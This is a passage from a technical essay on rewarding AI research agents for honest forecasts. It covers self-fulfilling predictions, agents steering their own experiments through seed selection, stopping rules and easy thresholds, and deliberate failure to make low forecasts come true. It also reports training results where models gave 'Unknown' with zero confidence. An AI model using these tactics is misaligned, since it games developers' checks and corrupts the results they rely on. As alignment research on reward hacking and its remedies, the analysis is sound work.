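No formula that uses only the probabilities of a question's possible answers can solve this. Suppose the recipe agent gives a new and promising change a 0.5 chance of helping. The prior, the two possible results and the two posteriors are then numerically the same as for the seeds, so the formula must give both experiments the same reward. The developer also has to specify which questions matter.

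Belikov also argues, from examples rather than a proof, that any reward based on information can trap an agent, and that the problem is "likely not solvable on agent's side". He suggests making the environment impose limits, such as an energy supply that the agent must keep replenishing. The equivalent for a research agent would be a charge for computing time. This would stop it from comparing seeds on large models, but it could still compare them on a model small enough to train in a minute, and would gain more bits for the same charge than from any serious experiment.

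### Information about a named question

The simplest way to specify relevance is to name a question and reward only information about its answer. If the question is whether the change to the recipe helps, the agent gets almost no reward for comparing two seeds of the old recipe once it knows how much accuracy varies between seeds. Kriz and colleagues do this with a fixed list of hypotheses.

The agent can still exploit the wording of a question that sounds relevant. Suppose the developer lets it choose which change to test, and the named question is whether the changed recipe scores higher than the old one in a single run of each. A change that makes no real difference, such as altering the learning rate in its sixth decimal place, will score higher about half the time, because the agent is again only comparing seeds. Its honest forecast is 0.5, so it earns 1 bit, more than twice what it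 earns for a change it has good reason to believe in.

The developer could instead ask whether the change raises average accuracy, over many seeds, by at least half a percentage point. The agent can then predict that a trivial change will fail, so it earns almost nothing for testing one. It earns the most by testing changes whose effect is probably close to half a point, because it is least certain whether those will pass. This distortion is much smaller, but the developer would get more useful information from testing a change that might add five points.

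### Do generic questions earn more?

A reward for information can also have a target that is only loosely connected to what the developer wants. Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InfoPO*, train language models to help users whose requests leave out necessary details. They reward the model for each turn according to how much the reply changes its next action:

reward = average of [log p(token | reply) − log p(token | no reply)]

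The average is over the tokens, or pieces of text, in the model's next action. Kong and colleagues get the second probability by replacing the reply with the words "No information found." Unlike rewards for growth in belief, this reward doesn't need a known correct answer.

Kong and colleagues worried that a model could earn this reward by asking broad questions, since a long, rambling reply might change the model's next action without supplying the missing details. They compared targeted questions, which ask for something specific such as an order number, with generic ones such as "Could you tell me more?" under two versions of their training. Both versions also reward success at the task, but only the full version has a gate, which reduces the weight of the information reward when some attempts at a task succeed and others fail.

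| | With the gate | Without the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted questions among the 10% of turns with the highest information reward | 58.8% | 32.3% |
| Generic questions among those turns | 12.4% | 31.2% |
| Average information reward for a targeted question | 0.359 | 0.241 |
| Average information reward for a generic question | 0.203 | 0.272 |
| Correlation between response length and information reward | 0.157 | 0.352 |
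| Average number of turns | 10.4 | 13.5 |

Without the gate, generic questions earned more on average than targeted ones. The formula is the same in both columns, but it uses the probabilities of the model being trained, so training changed which questions it rewarded. Response length doesn't explain the difference, because when Kong and colleagues compared questions with responses of similar length, targeted questions still earned 0.319 more than generic ones with the gate and 0.055 less without it.

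This is direct evidence that an information reward can favour worthless questions, but weaker evidence that the gate is the right remedy. The gate's value never exceeds one half, so removing it may have increased the weight of the information reward throughout training. A smaller fixed weight might have worked just as well. Unlike the averages below them, the shares in the first two rows depend on how often each model asked each kind of question.

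The reward for success matters. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with only the information reward averaged 0.312 across the benchmarks, compared with 0.455 with the full method and 0.267 before training. A 4-billion-parameter model trained the same way scored 0.319, slightly below its score of 0.326 before training.

The gate gives the information reward its greatest weight when every attempt in a group gets the same score. At the start of training on the hardest benchmark, this happened in 76.3% of the 7-billion-parameter model's groups. In open-ended research, where every attempt at a hard problem may fail, the information reward could be the only training signal for long periods, and nothing would steer the model towards useful questions. The model could then learn to ask the user for an arbitrary word and repeat it, because the reply would completely determine its next action. Kong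 and colleagues don't report this behaviour.

### Learning that helps with later questions

A developer who can't name one question in advance could reward results that help the agent answer a set of later questions. The developer records the agent's forecasts on these questions before and after an experiment and rewards the improvement in their log scores. Suppose there are ten questions about whether the recipe change helps larger models, each with a prior of 0.5, and the result on a small model predicts each answer correctly 80% of the time. The result improves the expected score by 0.278 bits per question, or 2.78 bits in total. Finding out that seed 1 beat seed 2 would get no reward, because it improves none of those forecasts.

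This fails if the agent writes the later questions. It can ask whether seed 1 also beats seed 3, seed 4 and so on. Three seeds can be ranked in six equally likely ways. Seed 1 beats seed 2 in three of them, and in two of those three it also beats seed 3. The first result therefore raises the probability that seed 1 beats seed 3 from 1/2 to 2/3, a gain of 0.082 bits. With a thousand such questions, the agent would earn 82 bits from a single worthless comparison.

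The developer therefore has to choose the questions and keep them hidden. The developer also has to take the earlier forecasts from a frozen copy of the agent, or the agent could deliberately make them worse. Over many rounds of training, the agent can still learn which topics tend to come up and stop investigating anything else. And the reward is too low for a result that bears on only one question, even if that question is whether a drug is safe.

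### Value for a decision

A reward for information can also depend on how much the information improves what someone does. In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) define the value of information as the increase in an ideal agent's expected return due to what it has learned. Under this definition, watching television has no value if nothing on it helps the agent act. Searching part of a maze and finding it empty has value because it leaves less to search.

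Suppose that adopting the recipe change saves the developer 100 hours of computing if it helps and wastes 200 if it doesn't. If the developer believes with probability 0.9 that it helps, adopting it saves an expected 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 200 = 70 hours. Doing the full run first and adopting the change only if it helps raises the expected saving to 90 hours, so the full run is worth 20 hours, minus the computing time it uses. The seed comparison is worth nothing unless the developer plans to use the better of the two trained models.

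The small run, which is right 80% of the time, is also worth nothing, even though it provides 0.105 bits. A disappointing result lowers the belief from 0.9 to 0.692, but adopting the change is still worth about 8 hours, so the developer adopts it whatever the result. Two independent small runs, however, are worth 9.2 hours together. Both disappoint one time in ten, which lowers the belief to 0.36, so the developer rejects the change and avoids an expected loss of 92 hours. If the developer rewarded each experiment separately for its effect on the decision, the agent would have no reason to start the first run.

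The agent can also use a false prior to inflate a reward measured in hours, just as it can with one measured in bits. If it persuades the developer beforehand that the change has only an even chance of helping, adopting the change appears to lose an expected 50 hours, so the developer plans to reject it. The full run then appears to improve the outcome by an expected 90 hours instead of 20.

The method also requires the developer to list the decisions and say what is at stake in each. This is feasible for a training recipe, but much harder for basic research, where a result may matter for a decision nobody has thought of yet. An agent rewarded only for its effect on the listed decisions would have no incentive to look for such results.

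Lidayan and colleagues offer a way to keep a general reward for information without letting it take over. Let φ be a measure of what the agent has learned so far, and let γ be a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The bonus at step t is

γφ(t) − φ(t−1)

When these discounted bonuses are added up, the intermediate terms cancel, as they do when a developer rewards growth in belief. If φ has an upper limit, the total over a long enough period is the same whatever the agent does. Lidayan and colleagues prove that if φ is bounded and never decreases, such a bonus can't make a behaviour optimal that wasn't already optimal for the real reward. The agent may still compare seeds for a while during training, but it can't settle on doing so at the expense of the real reward. The guarantee depends on there being a real reward, because if the bonus is all the agent receives,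 every series of experiments gives the same total in the end, and the agent has no lasting reason to prefer the recipe test to the seeds.

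## Steering results toward the forecast

Proper scores assume that the forecaster can't affect the outcome, but a research agent often can. People or other systems may read its forecast and act differently because of it. The developer may use the forecast to decide which experiment to run. The agent may also run the experiment itself. Fixing one of these problems may not fix the others. For example, if the developer seals the forecast until the result is in, nobody can react to it, but an agent that controls the training run can still make the forecast come true.

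### Forecasts that change their own outcome

Suppose the recipe agent's forecasts go to a team of engineers, who spend more time tuning the changes that the agent rates as likely to succeed. If the agent gives a change a probability q of success, it succeeds with probability t = 0.3 + 0.5q. The forecast is a performative prediction, which means it changes the probability of the outcome it predicts. Its fixed point is the value of q that equals the resulting probability t. Here that value is 0.6, because 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6.

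The expected Brier score has two parts, a loss for inaccuracy and a loss for unpredictability:

Expected score = −(q − t)² − t(1 − t)

| Stated probability | Actual probability | Loss for inaccuracy | Loss for unpredictability | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.0225 | 0.2475 | −0.27 |
| 0.6 (fixed point) | 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | −0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.21 | −0.22 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.16 | −0.20 |

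The agent does best by claiming certainty, although the change then fails one time in five. It loses 0.04 in accuracy but gains 0.08 because the extra tuning makes the outcome easier to predict. Under the log score, the agent does best by stating about 0.82 when the actual probability is 0.71. The forecast can also make the change less likely to succeed. If the success probability were 0.2 + 0.5q, the agent would do best by stating 0, and the engineers would then neglect the change, cutting its chance of success from 0.4 at the fixed point to 0.2.

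Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that this happens under every strictly proper score, meaning one for which honesty is the only best report when the outcome is fixed. The reasoning uses the convex curve G from Savage's theorem, which gives an honest forecaster's expected score at each belief. A forecaster that states q gets the height, at the actual probability, of the tangent to the curve at q. If the actual probability is f(q), the expected score is therefore

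G(q) + G′(q) × [f(q) − q]

Setting its derivative to zero gives the error in the best forecast, provided that forecast is neither 0 nor 1:

q − f(q) = f′(q) × G′(q) / G″(q)

Here f′(q) measures influence, or how far the actual probability moves when the forecast changes slightly. The error is zero only if the forecast has no influence at that point or the curve is flat there. For the Brier and log scores, the curve is flat only at 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if f is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best forecast has zero probability of being a fixed point, excluding forecasts of complete certainty.

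The same formula also limits the error. For the Brier score, G′/G″ equals q − 0.5, so the error is at most the influence times the forecast's distance from 0.5. With an influence of 0.5, the error can be up to 0.25, and the recipe agent's is 0.2. If the engineers paid less attention to the forecasts, so that the success probability was 0.48 + 0.2q, the fixed point would still be 0.6. The agent would then state 0.633 and the actual probability would be 0.607, an error of less than 0.03, which a developer could tolerate.

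For yes-or-no questions, the developer can make the error arbitrarily small by choosing a different score. If G is an exponential curve, e^(Kq), then G′/G″ is 1/K everywhere, and the error is at most the influence divided by K. To keep the error to at most 0.01 with an influence of 0.5, K must be at least 50. But the penalty for a small misstatement is proportional to G″, so with K = 50 it would be about 4,000 times larger near a probability of 2/3 than near 1/2. A model trained on this score would learn to forecast carefully near 2/3 but hardly at all near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every score that keeps the error this small has the same defect, even between moderate probabilities such as 1/4 and 3/4.

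With three or more possible outcomes, such as "helps", "hurts" and "makes no difference", no proper score can keep the forecast's error arbitrarily small. The best achievable limit on the error shrinks only in proportion to the forecast's influence on the outcome. To see how large errors might be, the researchers simulated 948 random linear relationships between forecasts and outcomes, with five possible outcomes each and a version of the Brier score. The highest-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the actual probabilities, and in a quarter of cases the distance was above 0.138. These relationships are simplified, and some give the forecaster far more influence than a research agent would normally have.

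An accurate forecast can still do harm when there are several fixed points. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper's AI that forecasts the probability of a bank run in a town where readers withdraw money if they expect one. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would each prove accurate. An honest forecaster expects a Brier score of −0.09 at 0.1 or 0.9 and −0.24 at 0.6, so it has a reason to avoid 0.6 but no reason to choose 0.1, the forecast that saves the bank, over 0.9.

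In other cases, no forecast can be accurate. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. For one type of patient, that care cuts the chance of death from 90% to 20%. Any forecast above 70% is then too high, and any other forecast is too low. A forecaster rewarded with the Brier score does best by stating exactly 70%, which gives an expected score of −0.13 but leaves these patients without the extra care.

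### Correcting for the forecast's influence

An audit can reduce the exaggeration but doesn't remove it. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, models a forecaster that pays a fine if an audit catches it misreporting. In one version, the outcome's probability drifts from its starting value towards the forecast. The recipe agent's situation is the case where the probability starts at 0.6 and drifts halfway to the forecast. If the expected fine is (k/2)(q − 0.6)², so that larger lies are more likely to be caught, the agent's best forecast is 0.6 + 0.1/k, which is 0.7 for k = 1 and 0.61 for k = 10. Chan proves that under a strictly proper score no fine, however large, makes honesty exactly optimal, unless the starting probability is 0, 0.5 or 1. The direction of the lie depends on how people react to the forecast. If confident forecasts make an outcome less certain,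 as when supporters of a sure winner stay home on election day, the forecaster does best by understating its confidence.

Chan's solution is to pay the forecaster a flat fee and rely on the fine alone. This works in the model because the auditor's chance of catching a lie depends on how far the forecast is from the honest probability. The auditor must therefore already know something about the honest probability, and Chan points out that an inaccurate forecast may look just as plausible as an accurate one. Chan also doubts whether anyone can impose such a penalty on an algorithm.

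Another approach is to prevent the agent from taking its influence into account. The developer collects outcomes under the current forecast, then trains the agent to match them as if they were fixed. If the agent starts at 0.9, the change succeeds 75% of the time, so the next forecast is 0.75. The two after that are 0.675 and 0.638, and the gap to 0.6 halves each time. In the literature on performative prediction, a forecast that this procedure leaves unchanged is called "performatively stable". Oesterheld and colleagues show that under a strictly proper score the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points. If there are several, which one the agent reaches depends on its starting forecast, not on which earns the highest score.

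### Would a trained predictor learn to do this?

In 2019, members of an online forum on AI alignment debated whether a predictor would learn to exploit its influence. The debate began with Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, about a prediction machine that may start making its prophecies come true. John_Maxwell (2019) replied in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* that machine learning systems don't do this by default. A model might find information about itself in its data, but it would treat this like information about anything else. To search for a self-fulfilling forecast, it would have to consider the effect of an answer before settling on it. A stock analyst might check whether a column calling a share overvalued would itself bring the price down, but a machine would need additional functionality to do the same.

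Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, disagreed. He argued that training favours simple models, and that a model forced by its data to represent itself would be simpler if it used the same machinery to make predictions and to predict its own behaviour. John_Maxwell responded that a model can be good at predicting its own outputs without any awareness that it produces them, and they didn't settle the disagreement.

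Lukas Finnveden, another participant, resolved part of the disagreement. If the training data are a fixed set of past situations and outcomes, no forecast can change them, so training gives no advantage to a model that takes its own influence into account. If the model forecasts the future and developers train it on what then happens, training will select models that exploit their influence, because they score better. John_Maxwell accepted that reinforcement learning of this kind could lead to self-fulfilling forecasts, and said he had been thinking of ordinary supervised learning. Finnveden expected a model trained on the outcomes of its own forecasts to look for fixed points. The later theorems suggest that it would overshoot them, as the recipe agent does when it states 1 instead of 0.6.

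A predictor can also drift into self-fulfilling forecasts without any search. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, gave an example with two outcomes, A and B. When the machine predicts A, A follows 99% of the time, and when it predicts B, B always follows. The machine doesn't represent its own influence on the outcomes. It assumes that they have a fixed frequency, estimates that frequency from experience and samples its predictions accordingly. If it predicts B half the time, B happens 50.5% of the time, so it predicts B slightly more often, and this repeats until it always predicts B.

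A research agent trained by reinforcement learning on its own new experiments is on the dangerous side of Finnveden's distinction. The danger also depends on how the developer groups the attempts. If eight copies of the recipe agent each send a forecast to a separate team of engineers, the copies that state 1 will score higher on average than those that state 0.6. But if the engineers see only one forecast and the developer scores all eight against the same result, seven of the copies can't influence that result. Subtracting the group's average score then removes most of the benefit of a more predictable outcome, and training mainly strengthens the more accurate forecasts. Training only on past results is safer still, but Hudson warns that a model could learn to optimize its score on historical data and then exploit its influence once deployed.

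### Forecasts that decide which experiment the developer runs

A developer can remove a forecast's influence by asking for a separate forecast for each possible response. The recipe agent could state one probability of success if the engineers do the standard tuning and another if they do extra tuning. If the forecast affects the result only through the amount of tuning, it has no further effect once that amount is known. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, prove that if we know only which variables can affect which, an accurate conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist only if the conditions cover every route from the forecast to the outcome. Specifying the amount of tuning wouldn't be enough if an optimistic forecast also made the engineers check the code more carefully.

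Conditional forecasts bring a new problem, because the agent can influence which of them the developer tests. Suppose the developer asks about two changes, A and B, and tests whichever has the higher forecast chance of success. The agent believes A has a 0.5 chance of success and B a 0.25 chance. If it is honest, the developer tests A and the agent expects a Brier score of −0.25. If it states 0.2 for A, the developer tests B, and the agent's honest forecast for B has a better expected score, −0.19. The false forecast for A goes undetected because the developer never tests A.

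The numbers come from a 2010 paper by the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm. They proved that if the decision maker always picks the option with the best forecast, no symmetric score (one that treats all outcomes alike) can make honesty optimal for a single forecaster. Boeken and colleagues add that if the developer can respond to forecasts in any way, no ordinary scoring rule that distinguishes good forecasts from bad can guarantee an accurate forecast even for the experiment the developer actually runs.

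Economists and computer scientists have proposed several ways around the impossibility result, and each requires something extra from the developer.

The developer can give every option some chance of being tested and divide each score by that chance, as with the rejected experiments described earlier. Hudson objects that a human decision maker often can't commit to randomly taking a very bad action, and that very small chances require a very large amount of training data.

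If the value of each result is clear, the developer can also reward the agent in proportion to that value, plus a small proper score. Suppose a success is worth 1, a failure is worth 0, and the proper score is 0.2 × (1 + Brier score). With an honest forecast, the agent expects a total reward of 0.65 if the developer tests A and 0.41 if the developer tests B. Boeken and colleagues prove that this works if the proper score can never outweigh the difference in value between any two options. However, the agent then gains more when the experiment succeeds, which is dangerous if it also runs the experiment.

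Boeken and colleagues' other proposal removes the loss for unpredictability and charges the agent only for inaccuracy. The developer runs the chosen experiment n times and computes

penalty = (p̂ − q)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1)

where p̂ is the share of successes. On average this equals the squared difference between the forecast and the actual probability, so an honest agent expects a penalty of zero whether the developer tests A or B. It also works when the forecast influences the outcome, provided there is a fixed point. The recipe agent would expect a penalty of 0.04 for stating 1 and none for stating 0.6.

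The method needs at least two runs instead of one, and it helps only if the uncertainty is due to chance. Suppose the agent states 0.5 because it doesn't know whether a change raises average accuracy. Whether it does is a fixed fact, so if each run is large enough to settle it, every run will give the same result. Then p̂ is 0 or 1, the second term vanishes and the penalty is the ordinary squared error, so the agent is again better off if the developer tests something predictable.

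### Making forecasters compete

Hudson avoids the impossibility result by using at least two forecasters. Each forecaster's reward is its own score minus the average score of the others, for whichever experiment the developer runs. The developer considers only the most favourable forecast for each experiment, then runs the experiment that looks best. With two forecasters, the rewards always add up to zero, so neither gains from making the outcome more predictable, because that raises both scores equally.

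Suppose both forecasters state 0.2 for A and 0.25 for B, the lie that benefited a single agent. The developer tests B and both get nothing. If one of them instead states its honest forecast of 0.5 for A, the developer tests A, and that forecaster expects to beat its rival by (0.5 − 0.2)², or 0.09. If one forecaster overstates B at 0.6, the developer tests B, and an honest rival expects to win by 0.1225. In every equilibrium, where neither forecaster can gain by changing only its own statements, the developer picks the better change and both forecasts for it are honest. Hudson also proves that a symmetric score can achieve this only if it has this zero-sum form, up to an added amount that the forecaster itself can't affect.

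The forecasters have little reason to be accurate about experiments the developer doesn't run, although a rival can gain by correcting a large enough error. If the developer chooses partly at random, honesty is strictly better for every experiment that might be run, and the developer can still exclude unacceptable ones.

The proofs assume that all forecasters know the true probabilities. Suppose instead that one agent has run a private pilot and knows that B has only a 0.1 chance, while its rival believes 0.6. Both give A 0.5. The developer goes by the most favourable forecast and tests B, despite the better-informed agent's warning. That agent expects to outscore its rival by 0.25, so it has a reason to keep the pilot secret.

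Hudson tested the method in a small simulation with eight possible actions and eight possible outcomes. A randomly generated neural network determined the true probabilities, and a simulated decision maker usually chose actions with forecasts it preferred. Hudson deliberately let training take account of how forecasts affected that choice. With an ordinary log score, the models became very accurate about the actions the decision maker chose, but their accuracy across all actions improved at first and then fell sharply. The decision maker's results stopped improving at about the same time. With zero-sum scoring, accuracy rose on both measures and the decision maker did better.

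In another experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to manipulate the choice. Zero-sum training between two slightly different versions of a model reduced the manipulation faster and further than training that ignored the forecast's effect on the choice. When the two versions made identical predictions, zero-sum training did no better than the other method. The environment is far simpler than a research project, but the results show that zero-sum training can work in practice as well as in theory.

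### When the forecaster runs the experiment

An agent that runs its own experiment can game the reward without stating a false probability. Suppose a fair test shows a gain with probability 0.9 if the change to the recipe works and 0.4 if it doesn't. The agent can set the probability that a useless change shows a gain anywhere between 0.4 and 0.9 by adjusting how it runs the test. If it sets this probability to t, its best forecast is t, which gives an expected Brier score of −t(1 − t).

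| Probability of a gain that the agent sets | Best forecast | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.09 |

The agent does best by forcing the probability up to 0.9 and forecasting 0.9. One end of the range is also best under any other proper score, because an honest forecaster's expected score is a convex function of the probability. If the range ran from 0.1 to 0.6, the agent would do best by deliberately lowering its chance of success to 0.1.

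This forecast is honest and perfectly calibrated, so no check on the forecasting record will reveal that the agent has made the experiment uninformative. If the developer thinks the change is equally likely to work or not, the fair test provides 0.214 bits of information about whether it works. Once the agent can produce a gain 90% of the time either way, the result provides none.

The agent has many ways to move the probability, and most of them look like ordinary research decisions:

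- **Seeds.** If two recipes are equally good, the new one wins about half of all comparisons between single runs. An agent that makes three comparisons and reports the best one shows a gain 87.5% of the time.
- **Stopping time.** An agent that compares one pair of runs at a time, and stops as soon as the new recipe has won more often than the old one, will get there within nine pairs 75% of the time.
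- **Tuning effort.** The agent can search longer for good settings for the new recipe than for the old one.
- **Choice of analysis.** With five independent measures of success, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, at least one will show an effect 23% of the time.
- **Self-set thresholds.** Suppose the agent expects a gain of half a percentage point, with a standard deviation of half a point. If success means gaining at least half a point, its chance is 50%. If success means not losing more than half a point, its chance is 98%, and the expected Brier score rises from −0.25 to −0.02.

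Research agents already select results after seeing them. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* tested AI Scientist v2, an open-source system that tries many versions of an experiment and carries some forward to write a paper. The system should choose between versions without looking at the test data, but the study found signs that it was more likely to choose versions with good test results. *Inference after coding agents* found p-hacking in some settings. Neither study rewarded agents for accurate forecasts, so they don't show agents steering results towards a prediction, but they suggest that an agent wouldn't need to learn a new skill to do so.

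### Preregistration and separate execution

Scientists limit this freedom by preregistering their studies, which means recording the plan before they see any results. A developer could require the recipe agent to record its forecast together with the number of runs, the stopping rule, the tuning budget and the analysis. The developer could also have a separate agent carry out the plan without seeing the forecast.

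| What the agent could do | Effect of preregistration | Effect of separate execution |
|---|---|---|
| Report only favourable seeds | Prevents it if the developer checks the logs | Prevents it |
| Stop when the result looks good | Prevents it if the developer checks the logs | Prevents it |
| Tune the new recipe more | Prevents it only if the plan sets equal budgets | Prevents it unless the plan itself is unequal |
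| Choose a favourable analysis afterwards | Prevents it if the plan specifies the analysis | Prevents it only if the other agent also does the analysis |
| Set an easy threshold | None | None |

Preregistration depends on the developer's checks. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* found that logs and code from the whole workflow were far more useful for detecting such failures than the finished paper. An agent can also prepare the result in advance, for example by secretly trying a hundred seeds and registering three on which the new recipe wins. It can then forecast success with near certainty and follow its plan exactly. The developer can prevent this by drawing the seeds at random after the agent has registered the plan. The developer can also have the agent state a probability for every threshold in a range, then draw one at random, so that the agent can't pick an easy one.

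A fixed plan is a drawback in open-ended research, where an early result often shows that the original plan was poor. The developer could let the agent register a new plan and a new forecast before each further stage. But the agent would also need to be scored on its original forecast, or it could abandon a plan whenever early results went against its forecast. To score the original forecast, somebody would have to finish the original experiment, at least some of the time.

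Proper scoring assumes that the forecaster can't influence the outcome. Having a separate agent run the experiment restores this assumption, as long as that agent has no stake in the forecast. If both agents are copies of one model, hiding the forecast may achieve little, since the second copy can probably guess what the first one stated. It matters more that the developer doesn't reward the second copy when the forecast comes true. The wording of the plan can also reveal the forecast. A separate agent may work harder on a change described as promising, and the forecast would then affect the result again.

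Having a second agent run everything is expensive, and occasional checks may not be enough. Suppose the developer independently repeats a random share of the tests of useless changes and scores the forecast against the repeat, using the agent's own result for the rest. The agent can still raise the success probability of its own tests to 0.9 and forecast the overall probability of success. If the developer repeats 20% of the tests, that overall probability is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8, and the agent's expected score is −0.16, compared with −0.24 for an honest test. The developer would have to repeat 60% of the tests before steering stopped improving the agent's expected score.

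Ignoring the agent's own results when computing the reward takes fewer resources. After the agent makes its forecast, the developer can repeat a random 10% of the tests, multiply the scores from those by ten and give no reward for the rest. The agent's expected reward then depends only on experiments it doesn't run, so it gains nothing by steering its own results. However, this makes rewards noisier, and the agent can still propose experiments whose results are easy to predict.

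## Failing on purpose to make a low forecast correct

An agent that controls its own experiment can raise the chance of success only to a limited extent, but it can nearly always reduce it to zero. The recipe agent can't guarantee that a change to the training recipe will raise accuracy, but it can easily make sure the change fails, for example by setting the learning rate so high that the run with the change never learns anything. It can then forecast a success probability of zero and be certain to be right.

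Under the Brier score, an agent that gives a change a 0.9 chance of success and tests it honestly scores −0.09 on average. If it gives the change a 0.5 chance, it scores −0.25. If it forecasts a zero chance and sabotages the test, it scores 0, the highest possible score. Sabotage also gets the highest possible score under the log score, and a calibration check can't detect it because the tests always fail as forecast. A developer can make failure less attractive by also rewarding success, but only if that reward is large enough compared with the reward for the forecast.

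Researchers have studied this problem in language models that answer questions and state their confidence. Such a model is often unsure of the right answer but can always give a wrong one. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues use the term "confidence reward hacking" for answering wrongly on purpose, with low confidence, because doing so earns a higher reward.

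### Rewarding right answers and honest confidence together

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add the Brier score to the usual reward for a right answer. They call the method RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If the model states a confidence q, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

y − (q − y)²

Suppose the model's answer has a probability p of being right. The expected reward is then

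p − [(q − p)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (q − p)²

For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence q equals p, the probability that the answer is right. The expected reward is then p², which rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its honest confidence. A deliberately wrong answer has p = 0 and can't earn more than 0.

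The log score can't simply replace the Brier score. An honest answer with an even chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193 on average, less than a wrong answer given with zero confidence, which earns 0. Damani and colleagues show that the argument extends to any proper score with a limited range, if the reward for a right answer is large enough.

In one test of RLCR, the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B was trained on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which asks about several supplied paragraphs. Some of the relevant paragraphs had been removed, so the model often had to answer with incomplete information. It got 62.1% of test questions right with RLCR, compared with 63.0% when trained only to give right answers, but its calibration error was 0.03 instead of 0.37. On six other datasets, RLCR gave slightly higher accuracy (56.2% against 53.9%) and less than half the calibration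 error.

### When a deliberate wrong answer pays more

Tan and colleagues allow any reward f(c) for a right answer at confidence c and any reward g(c) for a wrong one. They set three conditions for a scheme that a model can't hack in this way:

- f rises with confidence and g falls.
- Stating the true probability of being right gives the highest expected reward.
- An honest model's expected reward rises with its probability of being right.

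They also prove that if honesty is optimal, f never falls and g never rises as confidence increases, so in practice a developer needs to check only honesty and effort. An honest model with confidence c expects a reward of c f(c) + (1 − c) g(c), and the slope of this curve is f(c) − g(c). Since f never falls and g never rises, this gap is smallest at zero confidence, so the developer can check effort there alone. If a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at zero confidence, it does so at every confidence level, and getting better never reduces the model's expected reward.

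Now give the Brier term a weight k, so that a right answer earns 1 − k(1 − c)² and a wrong one earns −kc². At zero confidence a right answer earns 1 − k and a wrong one earns 0, so the scheme is safe only if k is at most 1. The expected reward of an honest answer is

c[1 − k(1 − c)²] − (1 − c)kc²

= c − kc(1 − c)[(1 − c) + c]

= c − kc(1 − c)

With k = 1 this is c², which is never negative. With k = 2 it is c(2c − 1), which is negative whenever c is below 0.5. A deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence earns 0 for any k, so with k = 2 a model does better by failing on purpose at any question it has less than an even chance of getting right. The table also includes a reward that adds the log score to 1 point for a right answer.

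| Chance of being right | Brier, k = 1 | Brier, k = 2 | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.225 |
| 0.25 | 0.063 | −0.125 | −0.312 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.193 |
| 0.75 | 0.563 | 0.375 | 0.188 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.575 |

With the log score, giving up is better when the chance of success is below about 0.65. All three columns follow convex curves, as Savage's theorem requires, but a convex curve can fall before it rises. With k = 2, a model's reward falls when its chance of success improves from 0.1 to 0.25.

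A model can also fail on purpose only some of the time. Suppose k is 2 and the model has a 0.4 chance on each of a set of questions, so that honest answers earn −0.08 on average. If it tries on one question in eight, writes gibberish on the others and states 0.05 on all of them, it is right 5% of the time, which makes it perfectly calibrated, and it earns −0.045 on average. Tan and colleagues warn that a model may give up only on some questions, and that developers can miss this if overall accuracy is rising during training.

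A quiz devised by Adam Kalai and colleagues helps explain why k = 1 is safe. A right answer scores 1, declining to answer scores 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above t. Nobody gains by answering wrongly on purpose, because declining always scores at least as well. Tan and colleagues show that averaging such quizzes over many values of t, with any weights, also gives a safe reward. Weights of 2(1 − t) give exactly the RLCR reward.

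### What happened in training

Tan and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model with each reward on four datasets. In HotpotQA-Modified, easy questions keep both relevant passages, medium questions keep one and hard questions keep neither, so the model has to answer the hard questions from memory. The table gives the share of correct answers after training.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
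|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 0.627 | 0.425 | 0.210 |
| Right answers and Brier score, k = 1 | 0.632 | 0.418 | 0.203 |
| Right answers and Brier score, k = 2 | 0.530 | 0.232 | 0.096 |
| Right answers and log score | 0.202 | 0.062 | 0.020 |
| Brier score only | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Compared with rewarding only right answers, k = 2 reduced accuracy by 16% on easy questions, 45% on medium ones and 54% on hard ones. A model that gives up where its chances are poor would be expected to show this pattern. On DeepMath-103K, a set of difficult math problems, accuracy with k = 2 fell below 0.001 at every difficulty level, while the model trained only for right answers scored 0.531, 0.394 and 0.419. Towards the end of training, hacking models gave answers such as "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

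Rewarding only the Brier score or only the log score reduced accuracy to almost zero on all four datasets. On BigMath, an easier set of mathematics problems, these models had a calibration error of 0.005, compared with 0.024 for the model trained with k = 1. A developer who judged the models by calibration alone would have picked one that got almost every question wrong.

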